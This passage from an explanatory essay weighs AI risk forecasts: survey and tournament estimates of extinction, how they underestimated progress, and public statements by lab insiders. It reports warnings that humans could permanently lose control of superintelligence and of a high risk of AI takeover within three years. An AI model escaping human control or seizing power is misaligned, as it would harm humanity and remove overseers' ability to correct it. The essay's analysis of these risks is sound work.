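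An even chance by 2043 allows for some chance by 2026, so the forecast wasn't strictly wrong, but that chance must have been small. Respondents to the same survey gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. If they spread their forecasts for mathematics over time in a similar way, they gave roughly a 10% chance to what happened. One such miss could be bad luck, but together with the tournament's misses, it suggests that in the early 2020s several kinds of forecasters underestimated how fast AI would progress.

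AI researchers do not always underestimate AI. Respondents in the later surveys gave later dates for 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts had also asked about in 2016, so they evidently thought many of the earlier forecasts were too early.

Forecasters do revise their views when they see progress. Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has run a panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry, alongside superforecasters and members of the public. That year, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 both experts and superforecasters had raised their estimates of AI's effect on society. The superforecasters moved further, and they now expected AGI slightly sooner than the experts, with a median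 of 2047 against 2050. But the panel still underestimated progress on software tasks. It predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would reliably complete tasks that take a person three to four hours, and a model reached that range before the survey closed in May.

What do such misses imply for the 5%? They bear directly on the chance that dangerous AI arrives, but not on the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. Take a researcher who thought HLMI 80% likely within a century and gave it a 10% chance of ending in disaster:

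0.8 × 10% = 8%

If HLMI now seems certain to arrive, the first factor is at its maximum, and the answer rises by only a quarter, to 10%. The second factor could rise too, because a faster arrival leaves less time to make the machines safe, but we can't work out by how much from a proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

After the tournament, participants estimated the risk of extinction by 2100 assuming that AGI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. Given these answers, evidence of faster progress should make both groups more worried, but it would leave most of their disagreement in place.

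These forecasting errors also make the 5% estimate less reliable. The researchers were wrong by well over a decade about a precisely described task in a technical subject, so we should expect errors at least as large on a vague question about the fate of humanity. Those errors could be in either direction, because someone who underestimates what machines can do hasn't necessarily underestimated how dangerous they are.

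### From anonymous surveys to named insiders

In 2026 public debate shifted from what the average researcher thinks to what individuals inside the AI labs say. The best-known examples are Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September and his colleague Evan Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade. Hubinger's figure is about nine times the 1.1% chance that AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave for extinction by 2050, and it covers a much shorter period.

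Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment, joined the company's board that same week. He wrote that if people build superintelligence without better alignment, he expects them to "permanently lose control of it", Axios reported. He went further in November at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, where he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. He gave no probability, and a takeover would not necessarily cause extinction.

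Insiders' public statements are a much worse sample of opinion than the surveys. AI Impacts wrote to everyone on a list and reported all the answers, including the zeros. Insiders choose whether to speak out, and we don't hear from colleagues who disagree or don't care. Anyone who quotes named authorities can also choose which estimate to report. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* cites estimates as high as 99.99%, from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy, while Yann LeCun considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

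The attention a warning gets doesn't make it more credible either. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compares Coxon's post, which had more than 100 million views, with a nearly identical one by Jan Leike, who left OpenAI in 2024. Leike's post had 6.1 million views, and Lichtenberg attributes much of the difference to timing, since Americans had meanwhile turned against data centres. Several of Coxon's colleagues backed him, but people who work together and read the same arguments don't provide independent estimates. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, though signing it didn't commit anyone to a probability of extinction.

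The incentives are harder to compare. Survey respondents were anonymous and received at most $50 regardless of their answers, so they had little reason to exaggerate or to think hard. Hubinger, by contrast, has to defend his estimate in public. There is little reason to suspect that it was marketing, because an employee is unlikely to attract investors by saying that the company has no plan for controlling superintelligence. Social pressure may be a bigger problem than money. Narayanan and Kapoor think that a high estimate has become a way to show commitment within the AI safety community.

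Insiders may have worked with unreleased models, and they know what their employers are doing about safety, whereas most conference authors have neither kind of knowledge. Their testimony is therefore good evidence on some questions but not on others. Geoffrey Hinton, whose own estimate is 10% to 20%, told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is "just making a wild guess". Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote in 2023 that his estimate had risen from about 20% to more than 80% in two years, according to the page of quotations on If Anyone Builds It.

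Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control is about the present. He leads a team that works on the problem, and the company could refute him by publishing a plan. Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". For a government that wants to know how well the laboratories have prepared, this testimony is more useful than the 10%, and no survey of conference authors could have provided it.
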